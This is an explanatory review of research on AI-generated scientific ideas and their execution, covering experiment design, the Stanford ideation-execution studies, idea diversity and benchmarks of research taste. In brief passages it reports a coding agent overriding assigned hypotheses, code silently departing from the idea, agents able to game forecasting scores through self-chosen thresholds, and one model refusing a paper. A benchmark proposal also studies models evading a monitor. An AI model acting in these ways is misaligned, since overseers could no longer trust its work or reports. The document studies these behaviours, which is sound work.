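Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, ran a real experiment of this shape. They paired two systems for managing research ideas, AIM and ScientistOne, with two AI coders. One task was to speed up attention, a calculation that language models rely on:

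| | Gemini-based coder | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| ScientistOne | 86.2 | 81.6 |

AIM scores higher than ScientistOne by 4.3 points with the Gemini-based coder and by 2.9 with the other coder. The Gemini-based coder scores higher than the other by 6.0 points with AIM and by 4.6 with ScientistOne. The order of switching makes little difference to these gaps, so the choice of coder appears to have mattered somewhat more than the choice of idea manager. This estimate is loose because both of ScientistOne's scores have margins of error above 3 points. On the other four tasks run with both coders, switching either component changed the score by less than 2 points.

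*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varies both factors, but only one at a time. One model, the "scientist", proposes experiments and another codes them. On a language-modelling task, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result, changing the coder while keeping OpenAI's o3 as the scientist moved the score from 0.20 to 0.72. Changing the scientist while keeping Gemini 3 Flash as the coder moved it from 0 to 0.61. Both roles matter, but because every run used either o3 as the scientist or Gemini 3 Flash as the coder, the results can't show whether the effect of one role depends on the model in the other. The pairing of o3 with Gemini 3 Flash appears in both sets of runs and scored 0.72 in one and 0.61 in the other, so a difference of about 0.1 between two models probably means little.

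*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) attributes 71 percent of the quality gap between AI-written and human economics papers to ideas and 29 percent to execution. Li used two AI models to rate the ideas and another to rate the execution in 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and by 0.90 on execution, and 2.23 is 71 percent of the sum. The study didn't test AI ideas carried out with human skill, or human ideas carried out by AI, so the percentages don't show what either change would achieve. They also depend on how widely the scores spread on each scale, because the gaps are measured in standard deviations. When an AI judge ranked the complete papers against one another, the execution ratings predicted a paper's rank better than the idea ratings did (correlations of 0.40 and 0.22), so the 71 percent doesn't measure how much ideas matter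 to a paper's overall standing.

### Removing or replacing one part

Research systems have more parts than an idea and an executor. To measure what one part contributes, an experimenter can remove or replace it and rerun the system. For example, an experimenter can give an automated researcher human ideas instead of its own.

Choi and colleagues estimated the value of selecting ideas by removing the component of AIM that groups the available ideas and ranks them by promise. Without it, the score on the attention task fell from 90.5 to 85.9. Removing only the grouping gave 89.0, and removing only the ranking gave 87.9. When they replaced the grouping with a standard clustering method, the score was 83.4, lower than with no grouping or ranking. This last result is too noisy to show that bad grouping is worse than none, but it illustrates the general difficulty that a part's measured value depends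 on what replaces it.

Removal also changes how much material the system has to work with, which could itself affect the results. Yu and colleagues controlled for this by shuffling information instead of removing it. Their idea generator reads a graph in which each link is labeled with a type of relation, and shuffling the labels kept the amount and form of the information the same. Compared with the shuffled labels, the correct ones lowered idea scores by 0.04 with one underlying model and raised them by 0.19 with another, each give or take about 0.12. Across the nine altered versions of the system that they tested, no difference on this measure remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

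Replaying the log of an old run, by asking what a new model would have done at each step, saves money. But after the first different action, the log describes a situation that the new model would not have been in. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports tests of this in which the researchers switched models partway through an agent's task. After an early switch, 92 to 97 percent of later decisions in a replay would have been judged against a state that never occurred. Reruns can also diverge when nothing has changed. In one direction of switching, 74 percent of early switches led to a different next action, against a baseline of 35 percent for reruns with the original model.

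### Threats to a fair comparison

Executors can change the idea they are supposed to test. Juneja and colleagues found that their coding agent replaced the scientist's hypotheses with its own unless they told it not to. Choi and colleagues use an AI auditor to compare the code with the idea. In one case, the idea was to use the standard exponential function instead of a custom approximation, but the code used the approximation. Without the audit, the system would have recorded the result as a test of the standard function. Executors can also fix a weak idea while implementing it.

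To keep executors from changing the idea itself, the experimenter can specify in advance which parts must stay fixed, allow ordinary debugging, and ask someone who doesn't know the idea's source to check the final code. The main analysis should still count altered projects under their original source, because dropping them would favour any source whose worst ideas were the ones that needed altering. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, executors replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six AI ideas, though Li and Chen note that the paper attributes only a small fraction of the gap to such changes.

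When an idea is vague, the executor has to decide what it means. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) describes fixed rules that turn a vague proposal into a set of possible designs and average their scores. The ambiguity of a proposal with *n* possible designs is 1 − 1/*n*, so it is 0 for a complete specification and 0.75 for a proposal with four possible designs. Scoring the cheaper and more expensive halves of the designs separately shows whether a conclusion depends on how generously the executor reads the proposal.

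A task prompt can contain hints that make a model's ideas look better than they are. The instructions for Juneja and colleagues' scientist model include examples of useful observations. One is that the input has 65 slices but the baseline uses only slices 28 to 33, which discards about 90 percent of the signal along that axis. This appears to describe one of their 22 test tasks, detecting ink in the Vesuvius scans. If the scientist model then suggests using more slices, whoever wrote the prompt deserves some of the credit. Comparisons between scientist models that all received this prompt are still fair, but comparisons with systems that use other prompts may not be. An experiment can address this by giving every source of ideas the same prompt and having an outsider check it for hints. Running the executor with the prompt but no idea also helps, because if the results are just as good, the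 ideas added nothing.

A poor executor makes all ideas look alike. When Juneja and colleagues used o3 as the coder on the Vesuvius task, the score was zero, compared with 0.33 for Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers who sent every idea to o3 could have concluded that all of them were equally bad. Very easy tasks have a similar effect. All four search methods scored 0.980 on a task involving toxic comments. Before the main experiment, it is worth giving the executor a few ideas known to work and a few known to fail, to check that the scores separate them.

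Reading the logs of failed runs also helps. Juneja and colleagues' AI scientist has to label each large drop in score as a fault in the idea or in the implementation. On a brain-activity task, two variations on a promising network did worse than the original. The AI scientist saw in the logs that both were still improving when training stopped, so it kept the approach and eventually reduced the error from 0.557 to 0.467. A rival system that looked only at scores abandoned the same approach. An AI model made these diagnoses, so a person should check at least a sample of them.

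People may mark a project differently if they know that an AI thought of it. The experimenter can remove names, put all the write-ups in the same style, and ask graders afterwards to guess the source. If they guess well, the blinding failed. AI graders may also favour writing from their own model family. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a way to check for this in a system that generates hypotheses about satellite data. It assigned GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each of three roles (filtering, writing and judging) in all eight combinations, and varied whether the judge saw only the hypothesis or also the details of the datasets. An interaction between writer and judge could then indicate favouritism. Huang and colleagues checked their AI judges against human experts and found that all of them were too lenient, which inflates scores but doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

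Leaving failed runs out of an average can change which source of ideas scores higher. Suppose one source provides ten ideas, of which five crash and five score 7, while all ten from another source score 6. If the average leaves out the crashes, the first source wins, 7 to 6. If each crash counts as the baseline score, say 4, the first source averages 5.5 and loses. Si and colleagues average only the ideas that ran, but they also publish the completion rate, so readers can see what share is missing. Researchers should decide how to score a failed run before they see any results, and report the average both with and without failures.

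An AI can often make 50 attempts in the time a person needs for one, and comparing its best attempt with the person's only attempt favors the AI even if the two are equally good. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a single attempt will average 5 and the best of 50 will average about 7.2. In Si and colleagues' mathematics task, the best result from a search over hundreds of Claude's ideas was 69.4 percent, narrowly ahead of the best entry from a Stanford class at 68.8 percent. This result fairly shows what the search can achieve, but it doesn't show that a typical idea from Claude is better than a typical student's.

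The bias can favour people too. On three *PaperBench* papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours and o1 scored 26.6 percent, but the human figure is the best of three attempts. Both sides should get the same number of attempts, or researchers should report how the best score rises with more attempts. Researchers should also choose the best attempt using different data from the final test, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Zou and colleagues choose each agent's best code on one set of data, then test it once on another that the agent has never seen.

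## Do AI-generated ideas hold up when they are carried out?

Two linked studies at Stanford University are the most direct test so far. In the first, experts who read research proposals rated those written by an AI as more novel than those written by people. In the second, other researchers spent about a hundred hours each carrying out a sample of those proposals, and the AI's lead disappeared.

### The two Stanford studies

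For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed ideas, and some did both. The reviewers did not know which ideas came from people and which from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas covered seven topics, including bias, factuality and coding. Most were new ways of prompting a language model, and a researcher had to be able to carry each one out within three months. The reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

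Reviewers can tell from a proposal whether an idea seems new, but they can only guess whether it will work. So in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had people carry the ideas out. Each participant named some preferred topics and got a random idea from one of them, without being told whether it came from an AI or a person. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Forty-three people finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ideas, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Each project got four or five reviews.

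The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's review score between the written proposal and the finished project. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
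| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing a difference this large if the two groups did not really differ, range from 0.001 to 0.025. Forty-three projects were enough to show this because the analysis compares each idea with its own earlier score, which removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas. The analysis also allows for reviewers being harder on finished work. They apparently were, since even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall.

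The final scores are much less conclusive. Human ideas scored higher on every measure, by 0.56 points overall, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once (the p-values run from 0.175 to 0.586). When the researchers counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score, but not for novelty. The first analysis is safer because reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that they can't confirm it.

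The study gives good evidence that experts overrated the AI's ideas before they were carried out, but only weak evidence that the human ideas turned out better when carried out. Quality also varied a lot within each group. Among eight projects that the researchers picked at random to publish in full, the five based on AI ideas scored from 2.3 to 5.0 overall, and the three based on human ideas scored from 3.0 to 5.3.

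### Why the AI ideas lost more

The reviewers' control scores don't support the explanation that the executors did a worse job with the AI ideas. Reviewers rated faithfulness to the original idea at 6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones, and code quality at 3.58 out of 5 for both. Executors with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113 for human ideas, but reported knowing their topics slightly better.

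Dropouts are a bigger worry. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea so vague that they would have had to invent the method themselves, and the researchers ended that project. The rest left for personal reasons. If some of them actually left because their ideas were not working, the finished projects make whichever source supplied those ideas look better than it is.

Executors made about three changes per project in both groups. They changed both the metrics (13 changes against 5) and the datasets (18 against 11) more often for AI ideas. According to the researchers, all the changes were to the experiments rather than the method. Ma and colleagues later found that executors had filled a gap in the method of seven AI ideas, which suggests that this account isn't entirely accurate. But filling a gap would normally help an idea, so it can't easily explain why the AI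 ideas did worse.

The AI also tended to propose experiments that were too expensive to run. One of its ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which was a large part of why the first reviewers were excited about it. The executor used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it. Six AI ideas, including this one, lost a planned human evaluation. When the researchers left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

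The researchers' main explanation is that reviewers consider more factors once they have results. When reviewing proposals, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did, but with the results they could see that it hadn't. One reviewer of an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" wrote that it "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Others noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods or heavy computing requirements, which almost nobody had raised at the proposal stage.

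This convincingly explains why scores fall, but it doesn't fully explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The human ideas faced the same scrutiny, and their scores held steady on three of the four measures. The AI ideas must also have had more hidden weaknesses, or proposals that made weaknesses harder to spot. Si and colleagues take roughly this view in their later work on automated execution, where they describe AI ideas as convincing to read but ineffective in practice. The experiment can't separate the two possibilities because nobody rewrote the AI's proposals to make them less persuasive.

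The result also comes from only 43 projects, nearly all about prompting, and from one model that is now more than two years old. The researchers chose prompting ideas because they need few resources to test, and AI ideas about training methods or data collection might fare better or worse. The agent also had to propose each idea without seeing any results, whereas a researcher would normally try something, look at the outcome and revise.

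### Letting the model see the results

Si and colleagues gave models that chance by building a search around their automated executor. In the first round, a model proposes 50 ideas for the mathematics task, or 80 for training a language model faster. The executor runs them and returns the scores. In the second round, half of the new ideas must build on ones that beat the baseline, and the other half must differ from earlier attempts. In later rounds, the share of ideas that build on successful ones gradually grows.

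On the language-model task, GPT-5 found better recipes when it could see earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without them. In ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the training time from the baseline of 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human entry on the task's public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. Opus kept improving as the rounds went on, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly levelled off early.

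On the mathematics task, AI ideas that changed the training algorithm made the model slightly worse on average, even though the AI could learn from earlier rounds. Across the whole search, the averages were 46.5 percent for Opus, 45.0 for Sonnet and 44.5 for GPT-5, compared with a baseline of 48.0 percent. Nobody tested a matching batch of human ideas, and most of those might fail too.

The best result on that task, 69.4 percent, came more from tuning than from a new idea. Sonnet found that a plain version of the training rule, without two of the usual corrections, worked better in this set-up, and it then adjusted the numerical settings. Its best idea for changing the algorithm itself reached 67.4 percent, still far above the baseline. Some of the models' other ideas, such as a bonus for giving varied answers to the same question, closely resembled papers from the previous three months.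 The models could not search the literature, so they can evidently come up with ideas that researchers consider worth publishing.

Si and colleagues also tried to train the model Qwen3-30B to generate better ideas by rewarding it for ideas that scored well. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent, with failed runs counted as zero. The best score in each round did not improve, and in research the best idea usually matters more than the average one. The model had converged on ideas that were easy to implement. On the language-model task, versions of two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end.

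Zitong Yang (2026), whose thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* includes this work as a chapter, concludes that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than people could explore by hand. The experiments support this, at least for small models. An AI whose ideas usually fail can still be productive if it can test hundreds of them overnight against an undisputed score. But it would be a poor source of ideas for a lab where each test takes someone a hundred hours. Si and colleagues did not check whether their winning recipes work on larger models or other datasets, so some of the gains may not carry over.

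### How varied are the ideas?

Testing hundreds of ideas only helps if they differ from one another, and the agent in the 2024 study repeated its ideas. Several large comparisons have since looked at whole collections of AI ideas, but none involved carrying the ideas out.

The largest study is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). Tang and Yang used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers and an instruction to produce something novel. To measure variety, they represented each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were less varied. This was true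 in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

The 7.5 percent gap is real but modest. The content of the ideas matters more for understanding what the AI contributed, which was mostly new methods for answering other people's questions. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas included a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method.

Two of Tang and Yang's other findings are harder to interpret. AI ideas stayed closer to their five starting papers than later human papers did (0.322 against 0.410), but the AI was told to start from all five, whereas the human papers only had to cite one and their authors may have been working on something quite different. AI ideas also scored lower on expected impact (0.387 against 0.492), but the two scores were measured differently. The human score comes from the papers' own citations, and the AI score comes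 from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. When Tang and Yang tested that second method on human papers, its correlation with the real citation scores was only 0.155.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, examined what kinds of research ideas language models produce. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea.

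Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas, depending on the model, started from the observation that separate lines of work should be joined, compared with 12 percent of human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, with each idea reduced to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of the models' ideas and 2 percent of the human ones. People were much more likely to replace one part of an existing method, as in the table-to-text project, where the group replaced the weak half of a network.

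The task itself probably encourages this, since combining the papers is an obvious response to six abstracts and a request for an idea based on the gaps across them. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other wordings, which makes the task a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the models still received a few related papers each time. Giving the models summaries of the full papers did not reduce the preference. Letting them reason at length before answering raised the share of connecting ideas from 50 to 71 percent for a small Qwen model and from 52 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

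*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research people did next. The proposals came from six models that could search the literature up to the end of 2025, and they covered four areas of AI research. An AI judge then checked how often 2026 papers in those areas had a counterpart among the proposals. Human papers rarely match one another closely, so the study used the rate at which they do as its standard. The 2026 papers had counterparts among the AI proposals at 18 percent of that rate.

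The models found the right problems more often than the right solutions. One 2026 paper deals with language models divided into many specialised parts, called experts, that lose time fetching the experts they need from slow memory. Its solution was to retrain the model to reuse experts it had fetched recently. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need. That might also work well, so an idea that doesn't match the paper's is not necessarily a bad one. Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas, also got the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

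*IdeaTaste* also reports the most encouraging result about variety. In machine learning systems, the human papers scored 85.0 on the study's 100-point measure of how much ideas differ from one another. Proposals from the model K2 Horizon scored 48.6 when it chose its own direction, but 84.6 when each run was assigned a different topic and could read earlier proposals. Much of the sameness may come from asking the same question hundreds of times, which a lab can fix by varying the question. The person or program that assigns the topics then helps conceive the ideas.

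In economics, Li found a similar concentration in finished papers. Of the AI-written papers, 74 percent used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 percent of the human papers. This method compares how two groups change after a policy affects only one of them. Li suspects that the software used to produce the papers caused the concentration, because it looks for policy changes that suit this method. If so, the software's design narrowed the range of ideas before a model generated any.

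These comparisons all share the weakness of setting an AI's untested ideas against published human work. A published idea has survived the researchers' own doubts, experiments and usually peer review, and it may have changed a lot along the way. People's first ideas might also look more repetitive than published work if they were collected in the same way as the AI's. The 2024 Stanford study avoided this problem by comparing AI proposals with human proposals.

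### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Newer models seem to have better ideas when the ideas are judged before being carried out. In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on 40 narrow research topics in computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. Each model wrote hypotheses once from a fixed reading list and once after searching the literature itself. Three AI critics scored them out of 10, giving originality the most weight. Scores rose with the recency of a model's training data, by 0.54 points per year with the reading list and by 1.16 points per year with the model's own search.

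Searching raised the scores of the strongest quarter of models by 0.76 points and slightly lowered those of the weakest. It made hypotheses more feasible, clearer and more specific, but not more original. This is plausible, since the datasets and methods found in a search can make a plan concrete without making the idea behind it new.

Seven award-winning human papers, rewritten in the same format, averaged 7.71, while the best model averaged 6.33. This comparison deserves less weight than the trend among models. An early version of the scoring gave famous papers 4.78, below the average model's 5.20, partly because the critics recognised the famous ideas and marked them as unoriginal. Mo and colleagues then revised the scoring over seven rounds. Their changes are sensible, but they made them because human papers were scoring too low, so the human lead in the final scores is not independent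 evidence that the human papers are better.

The studies of variety do not show the same progress. In *IdeaTaste*, the two models trained before 2026 matched more of that year's human ideas than the four newer ones did (26 percent of the human standard against 14). In Tang and Yang's study, only GPT-5.4's ideas had an expected impact as high as the human papers', but they were also the least varied of the five models' ideas. Most of the models in these studies are small or openly available, so the results may understate what the leading labs' best models can do.

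None of this shows whether the ideation-execution gap has narrowed, because measuring the gap requires carrying out both human and AI ideas. The simplest design would repeat the Stanford experiment with three groups of ideas in one batch: new human ideas, ideas from a current model, and some of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet ideas. Including the original ideas would show whether any change came from the model or just from different reviewers and executors.

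Such a study would need more projects. If the final scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point, the researchers would need about 50 projects per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 points, the size of the human lead in 2025. With three groups and 103 hours per project, that comes to more than 15,000 hours of work. AI executors would be far cheaper, but someone would have to check their work.

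The final scores should be the main result, with the size of the drop second. The drop can shrink because the ideas have improved or because reviewers have become more sceptical of AI proposals and score them lower from the start. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86 percent of the time, and they rated the AI proposals below the human papers before anyone had tested the proposals. Scores that start that low have less room to drop, even if the proposals are no better than Claude's were in 2024.

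## Can the worth of an idea be judged before it is tested?

Carrying out research ideas takes so much work that most evaluations of AI-generated ideas stop at the proposal. A person or a model reads about a page of text and scores it. To check whether the score is meaningful, researchers have to compare it with some standard of a good idea, usually expert preference, citation counts, acceptance by a journal or conference, or the results of the experiment.

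Many of these studies aim to measure *research taste*, which generally means skill at choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results. Each study tests something narrower, and a model can be good at one part of taste and poor at the rest.

### What experts prefer

The largest collection of expert ratings comes from scientists who judged ideas based on their own papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and the researchers discarded puzzles whose wording gave away the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue each one. Of the 6,749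 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers.

Of the three ratings, probability of being true best predicted whether a scientist would pursue a hypothesis, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they considered those less novel. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

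Expert preference therefore favors safe, familiar ideas. This is reasonable for someone deciding how to spend next year, but it will undervalue a strange idea that happens to be right. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey how often that happened. The scientists also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their answers.

Replacing the experts with AI judges saves time but introduces other errors. The three judges that Bao and colleagues tried gave nearly everything a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. Two of the judges also scored the authors' own hypotheses, and both rated the AI ones as more novel (6.67 against 4.36 out of 9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge). All three judges date from 2025, and newer models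 may do better.

Training on biologists' ratings improved a fairly small model, which could then pick the hypothesis that a biologist had rated as more novel 69 percent of the time, and the one rated as more probable 67 percent of the time. Bao and colleagues point out that both figures exceed the 61 percent agreement they found between reviewers at 46 academic conferences. The comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging full submissions. Still, the result suggests that expert preferences are consistent enough for a model to learn, though how useful that is depends on how often the experts are right.

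### TASTE: choosing between safety proposals

Expert preference matters most where experiments can't settle the question. This is often the case in AI safety research, because it involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme and worked out what questions might have led to them. It then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 such questions, 135 in all. One proposal would test whether a model can get past a monitoring system more easily after working inside it. It would compare attacks by a model that knows only the system's rules with attacks by one that has also seen transcripts of its own earlier sessions there.

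Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other was no better, at 49 percent. It rose to 68 percent only for judgments that a researcher had both discussed and marked as strongly confident. For strongly confident judgments made without discussion, it was 59 percent.

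Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment will settle.

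For the benchmark, the researchers kept pairs of proposals that one person had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the official answer on 77 percent of these pairs. Because these are clear cases, researchers would probably agree much less often about two proposals picked at random. A single person's preferences also determined the official answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. Without the four proposals that appear most often, human agreement was about 70 percent.

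In August 2026, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs. The rest scored between 41 and 59 percent. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the benchmark can't rank most of these models. For instance, Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, scored 56 percent, ahead of the much stronger Opus 5 at 51.

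Skill at other tasks did not clearly help. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48 percent, were both near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did poorly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69 percent of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 right. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 percentage points better on the same-question pairs.

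One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had long to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal for projects meant to last four months. The models judged from the text they were given, without discussion. Fable 5 scored 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 60 percent at its highest, so it might do better with more time or a chance to search the literature. The other models did not improve as consistently with more reasoning.

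The 77 percent estimate also comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals. Before the discussions, even strongly confident researchers whose scores differed by two points or more agreed with others on only 59 percent of pairs from different questions. The 59 percent figure covers a different set of pairs, but it suggests that a researcher working alone might do no better than Fable 5. The study does support the claim that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals with a partner.

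### Citations and publication decisions

Using citations to judge ideas avoids the need to ask experts. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Models compared summaries of papers two at a time, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking of the papers against their ranking by citation velocity. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models do not have superhuman taste.

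The researchers also suspect that citation velocity is a flawed measure. A summary leaves out much of what earns a paper citations, such as who wrote it, how well the method worked and whether the code is easy to reuse. Low scores on this test therefore don't show that models judge ideas worse than people do.

A new idea has no citations, so scoring it by citations means estimating them. The estimate that Tang and Yang used barely tracked real citations when they tested it on human papers. Predicted citations don't seem to track what experts find interesting either. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated AI ideas from 1 to 5 for interest. They gave a 4 or 5 to 23.3 percent of the ideas built from concepts with high predicted citations, and to 25.2 percent of those built from random concepts.

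Journals and conferences judge a whole paper, including the experiments and the writing, so we can learn even less about the idea itself from their decisions. And if two reviewers agree on which of two submissions is better only 61 percent of the time, some papers also get in because of who happened to review them.

A model trained on past publication decisions could still be useful. It would learn from thousands of verdicts, compared with 92 in TASTE, and a large sample averages out the quirks of individual reviewers. But it doesn't remove preferences that most reviewers share. Journals publish far more positive findings than null results (findings of no effect), so the model would probably learn to give a lower score to a proposal likely to produce a null result, however important the question.

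Ordinary language models may already have picked up this habit from the published literature. In the preprint survey, authors proposed a hypothesis of no effect in 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6 percent of the papers where the authors did propose one, none of the models did.

Comparing proposals with the papers a field publishes next, as Zhong and colleagues do, has a similar limitation, because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

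### Predicting the result

The outcome of the experiment is the most direct standard. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging, before the outcomes are known, which experiments are worth running, and tests whether AI agents can do this for their own experiments.

Six models each read seven recent papers on natural language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments as a single agent and another five as a team. For every experiment, the model registered a threshold that a particular measurement would have to pass and estimated the probability of passing. It then ranked each set of five from most to least worth pursuing. Another agent attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the work. One model refused to work on one of the papers as a single agent, which left 415 experiments.

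Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the measurement passed, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so their forecasts had some predictive value. Being able to read the paper's code and search the literature gave the agents no measurable advantage, since a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals forecast about as well. The average forecast of all six models scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents' own.

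An experiment can support its hypothesis and still fail its threshold, because the agent chooses the threshold. Four of the proposals for one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. The agent had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points in three of the proposals, and those results passed. It had set the threshold at 8 points in the fourth, and that result failed. An agent could also earn an excellent forecasting score without discovering anything, by registering only predictions that are very likely to pass.

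The agents' rankings were less useful than their forecasts. In 38 percent of cases, their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. However, the agents tended to list the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the same order. Taking the first experiment on the list worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8 to 15.

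Outside models that judged the proposals also preferred predictable work. Their first choices were less likely than a random pick to go beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. However, all of these labels come from AI models, and the auditors knew the results when they rated each experiment's value. The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know whether a researcher would have ranked the experiments better.

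Another problem with tests that use published results is that a model may have read them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which avoids this problem by using 21 biology results that seven academics have not yet made public. The model receives a hypothesis and some background, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Twenty-one results are too few for fine comparisons.

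Results can mislead too. They tend to look better for ideas that work quickly and at small scale, and careless execution can make a good idea fail. An experiment can also give a clear answer to a question that doesn't matter.

### When a proposal score is enough

A proposal's score can substitute for carrying out the idea if someone has checked that such scores predict results for ideas of the same kind. The check has to include some low-scoring proposals, because testing only the high-scoring ones would miss good ideas that the judges rejected. In the Stanford studies, the AI's lead at the proposal stage disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

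Without such a check, a score is still useful for finding faults that are visible in the written idea. A reader can use a search tool to see whether an idea repeats an existing paper, and a budget to see whether it costs too much. Most of the experiments that fell short in Kanke's study were sound but repeated earlier work or had little research value, so screening for repetition would have caught some of them in advance.

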